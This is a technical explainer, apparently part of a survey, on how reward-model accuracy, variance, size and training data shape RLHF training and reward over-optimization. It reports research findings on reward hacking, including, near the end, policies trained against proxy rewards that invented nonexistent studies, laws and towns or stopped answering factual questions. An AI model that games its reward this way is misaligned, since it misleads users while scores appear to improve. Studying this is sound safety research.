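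Dividing rewards by their standard deviation does not help much when good responses are rare. For right-or-wrong rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the average update is proportional to the variance without division and to the standard deviation with it. Without division, a policy that is right 1 percent of the time gets an update about 25 times smaller than a policy that is right half the time. With division, the update is still about 5 times smaller. If responses are sampled in groups of eight, 92 percent of the weaker policy's groups contain no right answer, so every response in them gets the same score and the group contributes nothing to the update.

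Division also amplifies noise. If several responses are about equally good, the differences between their scores may consist mostly of the reward model's errors, and GRPO scales those errors up to the size of real differences in quality. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum squared error in GRPO's estimated update is inversely proportional to the reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that omitting the division improved results when rewards were noisy and continuous, but made little difference when they were sparse and free of noise. A weak reward model is likely to be noisier, so this problem probably affects it more. Multiplying all the scores by a constant has a similar drawback, and Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that it did not change their results.

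They also ran GRPO with four public reward models and three policies of about 1 billion parameters. The table shows how much the ground-truth reward rose, as measured by another reward model.

| Reward model | Pythia-1B after SFT | Llama-3.2-1B after SFT | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.131 | 0.290 | 0.150 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.067 | 0.281 | 0.159 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.101 | 0.274 | 0.139 |
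| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.080 | 0.279 | 0.140 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three policies and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but never the largest rise in ground-truth reward. It was also the least accurate on the policies' own responses. GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B were both 70 percent accurate for Pythia. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the higher variance, but the policy trained with it gained only half as much, so neither accuracy nor variance explains the difference.

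The best reward model did vary with the policy, although for the two Llama policies the leading reward models differed by little more than the variation between runs. But these experiments provide little evidence on whether low variance slows GRPO, because they used only two responses per prompt. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, dividing by the standard deviation of two scores leaves only the sign of their difference. Apart from the KL penalty, the size of that difference therefore could not affect the updates.

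In larger groups, the relative spacing of the scores still matters after division. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the scores in each group to make their variance as large as possible while keeping the same average and staying within the permitted range. The adjustment can create ties but never reverses the order of two responses. Nearly all the scores end up at the top or bottom of the range.

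For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, scores of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 become 1, 1, 0 and 0. The GRPO advantages change from about 1.39, 0.28, −0.28 and −1.39 to 1, 1, −1 and −1. Yang and colleagues report that training becomes significantly more efficient than with plain GRPO. In this example, however, the rewards no longer distinguish the best response from the second best.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

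High variance at the start does not ensure fast learning either, because training may first move the policy toward the wrong responses. Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on the ground-truth reward. The table lists the benign and beneficial errors described earlier, along with two harmful types. All the categories follow from the formula for the push on each response.

| Error | Effect | Reason |
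|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful | The policy can earn more proxy reward by giving the bad response |
| A bad response that is more common than the best one gets a middling score, above the policy's average | Harmful | The bad response gains probability first and delays the best one |
| A response other than the best gets a wrong score that is below the policy's initial average | Usually benign | The push on it is negative and stays negative, because the average proxy reward does not fall during exact training |
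| A response that the policy almost never gives gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time | The push on it is close to zero |
| A mediocre response that is more common than the best one scores too low | Can be beneficial | The mediocre response no longer draws probability away from the best one |

The second type of error is easy to overlook because the reward model still ranks the best response first, so a policy that perfectly maximized its score would give the right answer. The error does harm by changing the path the policy takes during training.

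Ranking accuracy does not distinguish between these types of mistake. If a reward model ranks a bad response above a good one but scores the bad response below the policy's average, the mistake lowers accuracy as much as one that makes the policy worse. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a version of accuracy that ignores the first kind of mistake. In tests with 13 reward models, it usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though still not well.

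### How a mediocre response can stall training

In the earlier example of a helpful error, the best response was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the bad ones −1. Suppose the policy initially gives the best response with probability 1 percent, the mediocre one with 20 percent and the bad ones with 79 percent in total. Its average reward is then 0.01 + 0.16 − 0.79 = −0.62. The table shows the initial pushes with correct scores and with a reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1.

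| Response | Starting probability | Push with correct scores | Push if the mediocre response scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 | 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.20 | 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 | 0.20 × −0.02 = −0.004 |
| Bad, in total | 0.79 | 0.79 × −0.38 = −0.300 | 0.79 × −0.02 = −0.016 |

With correct scores, the push toward the mediocre response is about 18 times stronger than the push toward the best one, because the mediocre response is 20 times as common and its advantage is only slightly smaller. With the faulty reward model, only the best response gets a positive push.

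The early lead slows later learning. If there are three equally likely bad responses, then by the time the probability of the mediocre response reaches 90 percent, that of the best response has fallen from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent. The policy's average reward is then close to 0.8, so the mediocre response scores about average and the policy changes very slowly.

Even if the bad responses disappeared at that point, the best response would take more than 15 times as long to reach 50 percent probability as it takes from the start with the faulty reward model. The remaining bad responses lengthen the delay further because they keep the average reward below 0.8, so the mediocre response continues to gain probability.

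The faulty reward model looks worse on both accuracy and initial reward variance. It no longer separates the mediocre response from the bad ones, and its variance starts at 0.04 instead of 0.54. Shang and colleagues explain that with correct scores, the variance starts high but collapses as the policy concentrates on the mediocre response. The faulty reward model avoids that collapse. Initial reward variance can therefore be a poor guide to the rest of training.

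The theorem compares how long training takes to get close to the best response's reward. If p is the starting probability of the best response, training with correct scores takes time of at least order p^(−14/13), while training with the faulty scores takes at most order p^(−1). Ignoring constants, the ratio between the two bounds grows slowly as p shrinks and is still less than 3 when p is one in a million.

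The proof also covers only a narrow range of starting policies. When the mediocre response has a reward of 0.8, the proof requires the bad responses to start with a combined probability of 4 to 8 percent, so the mediocre one starts above 90 percent. The worked example falls outside that range, as do Shang and colleagues' simulations, which used the same rewards but started the mediocre response at 50 percent and the best one at 5, 10 or 15 percent. The simulations still showed the same stall, which lasted longer when the best response started with a lower probability.

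If the network represents the best and mediocre responses with shared features, raising the probability of the mediocre one also helps the best one. When the two responses are extremely similar, the policy may reach the best one only if the mediocre one is rewarded. If their features conflict, the policy takes longer to reach the best response and may never reach it. Rewarding a mostly correct proof could therefore help the policy reach a correct one, while rewarding a polite refusal to answer probably would not.

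### Partial credit for following instructions

When a task has several requirements, developers also choose whether to give partial credit or reward only responses that meet all of them. If only complete success counts, partial credit overrates incomplete responses and may stall training when they are common.

Shang and colleagues tested this on 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They added the same two constraints from IFBench, a benchmark for following precise instructions, to every prompt. One pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using 96 responses per prompt. One reward scheme gave half a point for each constraint that a response met, and the other gave one point for meeting both and nothing otherwise.

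When the starting policy met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. With all-or-nothing rewards, the policy learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the starting policy met both constraints about equally often, both schemes tended to work. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

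The researchers chose constraint pairs to illustrate these outcomes, so the experiment does not show how common each one is. With some other pairs, Qwen3-1.7B learned both constraints quickly from partial credit even though one was much easier at the start. In some of those cases, all-or-nothing rewards failed because the policy almost never met both constraints. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work on such tasks in which starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing rewards worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

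### Simplifications, and where accuracy still matters

Razin and colleagues prove their lower bound on training time for general language models, but their comparisons between reward models assume a tabular policy. Shang and colleagues consider a single prompt and use a *linear softmax* policy, in which fixed features determine how learning one response affects another. Real networks change their features during training and learn from many prompts at once.

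Both analyses also assume exact gradients and very small steps. In practice, developers estimate gradients from a few samples, which makes it even harder to learn from small gaps and rare responses. However, both groups ran their language-model experiments with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients, which may partly compensate for gradients that are small on every prompt. Developers can use the theory to understand why learning can be slow, but not to predict how many steps a particular model will need.

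The results do not apply to best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-N at any N, because the highest-scoring response is always the best in the sample. The accurate reward model with small gaps, which was 23 times slower in the earlier example, would lead to the same choices as the ground-truth reward.

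Accuracy also matters more as training continues. A less accurate reward model can produce faster gains at first, but it is more likely to give its highest scores to responses that are not the best. When Razin and colleagues ran training long enough in their experiments, the ground-truth reward leveled off sooner with imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

With a KL penalty, small gaps between scores can limit how good the final policy gets, not just how fast it learns. At β = 0.05, the accurate scores of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 lead to an average true score of only 0.75, however long training lasts. Lowering β to 0.0005 raises the average to almost 2, the best possible. But if the reward model ranks the wrong response first, lowering β only moves the policy closer to that response.

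## Simulated preferences: how reward-model size and data delay over-optimization

A policy that moves far enough from its starting point will reach responses that its reward model overrates. To measure that distance, researchers need quality ratings for thousands of responses at many stages of training, which would be very expensive to collect from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), and many later experiments follow their design.

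### A reward model in place of human judges

The large reward model, called the *gold* model, defines quality. It labels pairs of responses, and the researchers train smaller *proxy* reward models on those labels. They then optimize a policy against a proxy and score its responses with the gold model. Gold scores require only compute, so the researchers can track the ground-truth reward throughout training.

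Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 comparisons and held out a tenth for testing. They always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained none of the disagreement found among human labelers. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy using best-of-N and PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

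One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing among 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 responses, it picked one about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

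### The shape of over-optimization

Gao and colleagues measure how far the policy has moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The average gold score R then follows one of two formulas:

best-of-N: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The coefficient α describes the gain from optimization, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the β that sets the weight of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

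For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed with size, and β again fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If so, a larger reward model helps mainly because its scores stay reliable farther from the starting policy.

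Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Share of the peak gain at half that distance | 75% | 85% |
| Share of the peak gain at twice that distance | 0% | 61% |

The percentages are the same for any positive α and β. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, half the distance means a quarter of the divergence. A developer who stops at half the peak distance still gets most of the possible gain, and loses much less of it than one who continues to twice the peak distance.

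### A small and a large proxy

Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients without listing the values, so this example uses invented values that follow the same pattern. Suppose that under reinforcement learning α is 0.5 for both proxies, while β is 0.20 for the small proxy and 0.16 for the large one.

| KL divergence from the starting policy | Gold score, small proxy | Gold score, large proxy |
|---|---|---|
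| 5 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.90 (peak) | 1.16 |
| 70 | 0.63 | 1.34 (peak) |
| 148 | 0.00 | 1.22 |

The benefit of a larger proxy depends heavily on how long training lasts. At a divergence of 5, the large proxy's lead is only about 10 percent. Stopping at 20 with the small proxy gives two-thirds of the large proxy's best result. By 70, the best stopping point for the large proxy, the small one has lost 30 percent of its peak gain, and by 148 it has lost all of it. A comparison only at 148 would make the small proxy look useless, even though stopping earlier would have produced a much better policy than the starting one.

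With best-of-N, a poor choice of N matters less at ordinary sample sizes because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. If the gold score peaks at N = 150, the formula gives 83 percent of the peak gain at 10 samples and 95 percent at 1,000. The gain would not disappear until N reached tens of millions.

### Data as a substitute for size

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did barely better than guessing, and optimizing against them achieved little. Larger proxies did not need much less data to cross this threshold, though Gao and colleagues note that some of OpenAI's other internal results contradicted this. Beyond the threshold, more data improved every proxy, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

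Repeating the same data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the test loss to 0.686, from the 0.693 that guessing gives, and four passes lowered it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The experiments also gave weak evidence that proxies with equal test loss withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. If this holds generally, a developer could make up for a small reward model by collecting more comparisons.

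However, the return on extra data diminishes quickly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could achieve. For the smallest proxy, the peak gain rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. This formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 99.0 percent for log M, 80 percent for √M and 57 percent for M.

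Their explanation is that optimization resembles picking the best of many random draws. If the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of n independent draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log n). A policy is limited both by how far it may move and by how many responses the comparisons describe:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of responses in the data that are relevant to a given prompt. Increasing K beyond the logarithm cannot raise the bound, so Aouad and colleagues suggest setting K at roughly log(pM). With M = 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, K would be 6.9, and ten times as much data would raise it only to 9.2. In practice p is unknown, so the formula can guide how K should grow with the data but cannot give its exact value.

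The same trend appeared when Aouad and colleagues sampled labels with probabilities based on the score gap, which made 33.6 percent of them differ from the noise-free labels. They applied best-of-N and an idealized form of KL-penalized optimization to responses they had already sampled, without training any policies. The results therefore show how much useful information the proxies contained, but not whether policy-gradient training would use it well.

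### KL penalties and fresh labels

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve its gold score. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected quality much as stopping early would. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

Early stopping is easy in a simulation because the gold curve shows where the peak is. A developer working with human preferences has only the proxy score, which keeps rising past the peak, and so must collect fresh human judgments or run another independent evaluation to find the peak.

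Fresh labels can also extend the useful part of training. If a developer regularly retrains the reward model on new responses, the policy never moves far from the responses that the current reward model has learned from. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance d into k equal rounds would add β·d·log k to the gold score, provided that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. In the example above, the small proxy achieves 0.76 at a divergence of 5. Two such rounds would cover the same distance as one run to a divergence of 20, but would yield 1.52, compared with 0.90 for the single run and 1.34 at the large proxy's peak.

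These assumptions are probably too optimistic. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining the reward model slowed over-optimization, but each round helped less than the one before. Retraining also requires new labels, so part of the money saved by using a smaller reward model goes to collecting more data.

### Does a larger policy exploit a weak reward model faster?

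Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters to test whether a more capable policy exploits the reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. At least in this setting, a reward model that was safe for the small policy up to a given divergence was about equally safe for the large one.

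Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) got a different result in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, where they trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. Their proxies were language models that picked the better of two stories, some directly and others after writing out their reasoning. When the proxy was a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, gold ratings peaked around step 130 for the largest policy and around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. The two smallest policies were still near their peaks when the recorded training ended at about step 460.

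The two results may be compatible, because Gao and colleagues measured progress by divergence and Raychev and colleagues measured it by training steps. But a developer who moves to a larger policy and keeps the same number of steps may train for too long.

### Over-optimization in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, yet it produces similar curves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same preference pairs. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, varied how strongly the loss held each policy near its starting point, and used GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores.

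Performance rose and then fell as the policies moved farther from the starting model. With loose constraints, the policies often did best after a quarter of a pass over the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d, the square root of that divergence, did about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better supported than any one formula for it.

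Size mattered here too, as the 1-billion-parameter policy over-optimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter policy was less prone to over-optimization and showed little or no decline with IPO. In DPO the policy's own probabilities define the reward, so a small policy also amounts to a small reward model. This result therefore need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters.

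DPO can shift probability to responses that nobody has rated, because its loss depends only on the responses in the data. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, and each wins one of two comparisons between them. The loss is then lowest whenever their probabilities stay equal. The policy could minimize it by producing each response half the time, or by moving almost all its probability to a third, unrated response. Rafailov and colleagues observed such shifts in a small artificial task. More preference pairs rule out some of these solutions, but no dataset covers all the responses a language model can write.

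### Ensembles of small reward models

A developer can train several small reward models instead of one large one, varying their random starting weights or their data. The simplest ensemble averages their scores. More cautious versions use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree, so a response that only one model overrates gets a low score. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which ensembles reduced over-optimization.

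How much averaging helps depends on whether the members make the same mistakes. If each of n members has errors of equal variance and any two have correlation c, averaging leaves this share of the variance:

c + (1 − c)/n

With five members, the share is 20 percent if errors are independent, 60 percent if their correlation is 0.5, and 84 percent if it is 0.8. Adding more members can never reduce the share below the correlation, c. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which ensemble members that shared the same pretraining made correlated errors. Copies of one small language model may therefore all give a bad response a high score, and neither using the lowest score nor penalizing disagreement would then prevent the policy from exploiting the error.

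In a LessWrong discussion of *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a commenter who appears to be Gao expected poor results from simple ensembles whose members differ only in how the data is split or shuffled, but called this a guess based on few experiments. More elaborate ensembles could do better, but they may still need a lot of compute. Five models with 0.6 billion parameters together need about as much compute per response as one model with 3 billion.

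Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, point to the cost of training and maintaining several large models and instead propose a single reward model that represents its own uncertainty and builds each score from a small number of features. They report that it substantially reduces over-optimization. Such methods, like ensembles, are meant to make a reward model of a given size more robust, since small proxies are not robust enough.

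### Results with current models

Raychev and colleagues tested judges from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with a 32-billion-parameter gold model from the same Qwen3 family. They report results as Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of comparisons. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, judges that gave only a verdict produced these ratings, averaged over each run's five best checkpoints:

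| Size of the judge | Gold rating of the policy |
|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1467 |
| 8 billion | 1513 |
| 14 billion | 1630 |

The gap between the first and last rows means that the policy trained with the largest judge would win about 72 percent of comparisons, by the gold model's scores. It can therefore be worth making the judge larger than the policy. But an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 1645, slightly more than the smaller policy trained with the largest judge. A larger judge also did not always help, since among judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter one did a little better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

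The length of training could even change which judge produced the better policy. A policy trained with a specially trained 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at 803 in a separate set of ratings, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with the same judge without its special training scored 542. The specially trained judge was therefore the better choice only if the developer stopped training the policy in time.

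Strong constraints don't always help either. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the DPO constraint from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1122. The most strongly constrained policies seem to have stayed well short of the point where the judge's errors would outweigh its benefits.

Wang and colleagues found that gold reward plateaued instead of declining. They trained policies with about 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies of similar size, using RLOO with a KL penalty. By step 600, between 41 and 66 percent of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. In one run, that share rose from 7 percent at step 50 to 39 percent at the end, while gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. In the main runs, gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The drop was larger with a weak penalty than with strong ones, which fits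 Gao and colleagues' account of the penalty as a form of early stopping.

These proxies had nearly equal accuracy but led to different behavior. Wen and colleagues, using a variant of the gold-model design, likewise found that reward models of similar accuracy could differ greatly in how policies over-optimized against them. Proxy size and training data therefore help predict when over-optimization begins, but not which faults the policy will learn.

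### Errors that the gold model cannot reveal

The gold model is itself an imperfect reward model. In the riddle example, choosing among 30,000 responses led to an answer about potholes. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 for the correct answer, "A sponge".

If the gold model overrates long or confident responses, proxies trained on its labels learn to do the same, and the simulation scores the shared error as quality. A policy can therefore become worse by human standards sooner than the simulation shows. The simulation may also exaggerate the benefit of a larger proxy, which can learn the gold model's peculiarities more exactly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

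In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the gold model agreed with Reddit votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but this is weak evidence of its reliability on stories from a heavily optimized policy. In one highly rated set of outputs, 94 percent of the stories began with the same line. The gold model generally rated policies higher when their judges had given verdicts without reasoning. But when a different judge with 235 billion parameters compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose those policies' stories in only 42. That judge also came from the Qwen3 family, so this check was not fully independent.

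Wang and colleagues reduced the risk by averaging two gold models built on different language models and checking them against judges from another model family. The two gold models agreed on 91.4 percent of pairs. But both were versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, so they may have learned some of the same errors from their preference data.

Even a good gold model can miss harm that the test prompts do not cover. Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues' Llama policy answered 35 percent of a set of factual questions correctly. After training with a Llama proxy, it answered 2 percent correctly and usually explained how to look up the answer instead. Policies trained with a Qwen proxy instead invented details about nonexistent things, such as studies, laws and towns, in at least 97 percent of tests. The average gold reward on ordinary prompts did not reflect either change, because those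 prompts rarely included such questions.

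## Experiments that vary reward-model accuracy and measure the trained model

Three studies varied the accuracy of reward models and then measured the policies trained with them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, stopped reward-model training at different points and reported that moderately accurate reward models worked best. Wen and colleagues flipped some of the preference labels and found that policies generally improved as reward-model accuracy rose. Razin and colleagues changed which responses the reward models learned from and found that a perfectly accurate reward could be worse to train on than a less accurate one. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because each method of lowering accuracy also changes the reward model in other ways.

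### Stopping reward-model training early

Chen and colleagues used PPO to train policies to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. The policies were T5 models with roughly 60, 220 and 770 million parameters. Separate reward models, all using Longformer, a network designed for long texts, scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers varied how many steps these reward models had trained for, then evaluated the policies with three other reward models chosen for their accuracy.

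| Criterion | Training steps of the reward models | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44–70% | 70.9% |

For each criterion and policy size, a moderately accurate reward model gave the best result. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting, which makes the policy generalize less well.

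The evaluators were too inaccurate to establish that moderately accurate reward models train better policies. They were wrong in 22 to 30 percent of cases and only about one percentage point more accurate than the best reward models, so small differences between policies could come from their errors. But these errors don't explain why the policies trained with moderately accurate reward models scored higher. If the evaluators shared errors with the most accurate reward models, they would tend to favor the policies trained with those models.

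Chance is a more likely explanation. The published settings list one random seed, and the main finding concerns where the single best policy appeared. If ten reward models were all accurate enough to work equally well, luck would decide which one produced the best policy, and the most accurate would do so only one time in ten. A less accurate model would then usually produce the best policy in all or most of the nine combinations of criterion and policy size. A better test would train several policies with the most accurate reward model and several with a moderately accurate one, and compare the averages.

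After two training steps, the factuality model was already right 64 percent of the time, probably because about that share of the examples had the same label. Besides being less accurate, a barely trained model may therefore approve answers much more or less readily than a fully trained one. For relevance and factuality, Chen and colleagues turned each verdict into a fixed reward or penalty, so a model that approved more answers would give more reward.

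No single mechanism fits the results for relevance, factuality and completeness. The best-performing reward models gave higher average rewards than the most accurate ones for relevance and factuality, but lower ones for completeness. Their rewards varied more for relevance and completeness, but less for factuality. The policies trained with them stayed closer to the starting policy for relevance, but moved farther from it for factuality and completeness.

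Chen and colleagues stopped a run once its KL divergence passed 20. This threshold limits reward hacking, but it also shortens training for reward models that move the policy quickly. In the simulations by Gao and colleagues, the advantage of a better reward model was greatest after long optimization, which such a threshold may cut off. Chen and colleagues used one dataset and one reward-model architecture. They did not vary the size of the reward model, so their results do not show that a small one can beat a large one.

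### Flipping preference labels

Wen and colleagues started ten reward models and the policy from the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained the reward models on about 105,000 preference pairs from public datasets, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model then took a turn as the ground truth, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one they calculated how much of the possible improvement the proxy achieved:

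share of possible gain = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

J is the average ground-truth reward, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimized against the proxy, and π* the policy optimized the same way against the ground truth. A value of 1 means the proxy did as well as the ground truth, and a negative value means optimizing against the proxy made the policy worse.

The experiments used RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs, to measure reward-model accuracy, and used its 2,733 distinct prompts to evaluate the policies. Best-of-N used 1,280 sampled responses per prompt for each reward model, about 35 million in total. The PPO runs had no KL penalty.

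| Optimization method | Pearson correlation between accuracy and gain | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,280 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PPO | 0.64 | 0.61 |

These correlations are fairly high, although Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. A straight-line fit on accuracy would account for about 57 percent of the variation in gains for best-of-N and 41 percent for PPO. The estimates are less certain than they would be with 90 independent combinations, because these combinations reuse the same ten reward models.

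Even so, reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different gains. The degree of over-optimization also depended on which reward model served as the ground truth. The ground-truth reward hardly fell as best-of-N drew more samples when that model was trained on unflipped labels, but it fell visibly for nearly all the proxies when 15 percent of the labels were flipped.

Accuracy seemed to predict the trained policy's performance better when PPO included a KL penalty. The rank correlation between the two was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.10. But the main experiment, also without a penalty, had given 0.61 with the same reward models, so much of this difference could be noise. As the penalty increased, the most accurate reward model became less likely to produce the best policy. Wen and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty limits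 how much even the best reward model can improve the policy.

### Which test pairs predict the trained policy

Accuracy depends on the prompts and responses in the test set, so Wen and colleagues also checked which test sets best predicted the results. They replaced RewardBench's responses with ones sampled from a single model and obtained these rank correlations:

| Source of the test responses | Best-of-N | PPO |
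|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench responses | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B, the policy itself | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Test sets of responses from the policy itself gave a slightly higher correlation than the others for PPO, but the lowest for best-of-N. Wen and colleagues conclude that a good test set may not need responses from the policy.

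The quality of the responses being compared mattered more. Accuracy was most informative for PPO when the test compared a very good response with an average one, while comparisons between average and poor responses worked better for best-of-N. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further toward high-scoring responses, so the reward model must rank good responses reliably.

The correlation between accuracy and gains also depended on the prompts. With best-of-N, accuracy on programming prompts had a correlation of 0.72 with gains on programming, while accuracy on ordinary chat had a correlation of only 0.29 with gains on mathematics. With PPO, this match between categories largely disappeared, and accuracy on mathematics hardly predicted gains on mathematics (0.15). One possible reason is that PPO trains a single policy on all the prompts, so learning from one category affects the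 others. The correlation for PPO also fell steadily as the researchers paraphrased more of the test prompts, while for best-of-N it changed less.

Testing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO, and from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N. When the researchers fixed the total number of responses, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts. But when they fixed the number of noisy pairwise comparisons annotators would have to make, extra responses per prompt brought no significant benefit for PPO.

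### Training reward models on the policy's own responses

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B after SFT as the policy and ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the ground-truth reward. They trained five reward models, each starting from the SFT model, on about 33,000 prompts, and trained the policy on another 8,300. The reward models differed in the share of prompts, from 0 to 100 percent, that had on-policy training pairs. For the other prompts, the pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose responses other models had written. ArmoRM labeled all the pairs.

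The researchers also trained policies on the ground-truth reward and on the perfectly accurate, low-variance version of it described earlier. The table gives each reward's variance for the starting policy and its accuracy on both kinds of pairs.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
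| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate but low-variance reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

A reward model trained on an even mix of on-policy and off-policy pairs kept most of the advantages of both. It was 5.3 points more accurate on the policy's responses than the reward model trained only on off-policy pairs, and only 0.4 points less accurate on responses from other models.

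Razin and colleagues trained the policy with RLOO for six epochs, running each setup three times. Because of how their software counts, two epochs make up one full pass over the prompts. They then calculated how well each property of the rewards predicted the rise in ground-truth reward after one epoch:

| Property | Pearson correlation with ground-truth gain |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
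| On-policy accuracy | −0.28 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.51 |
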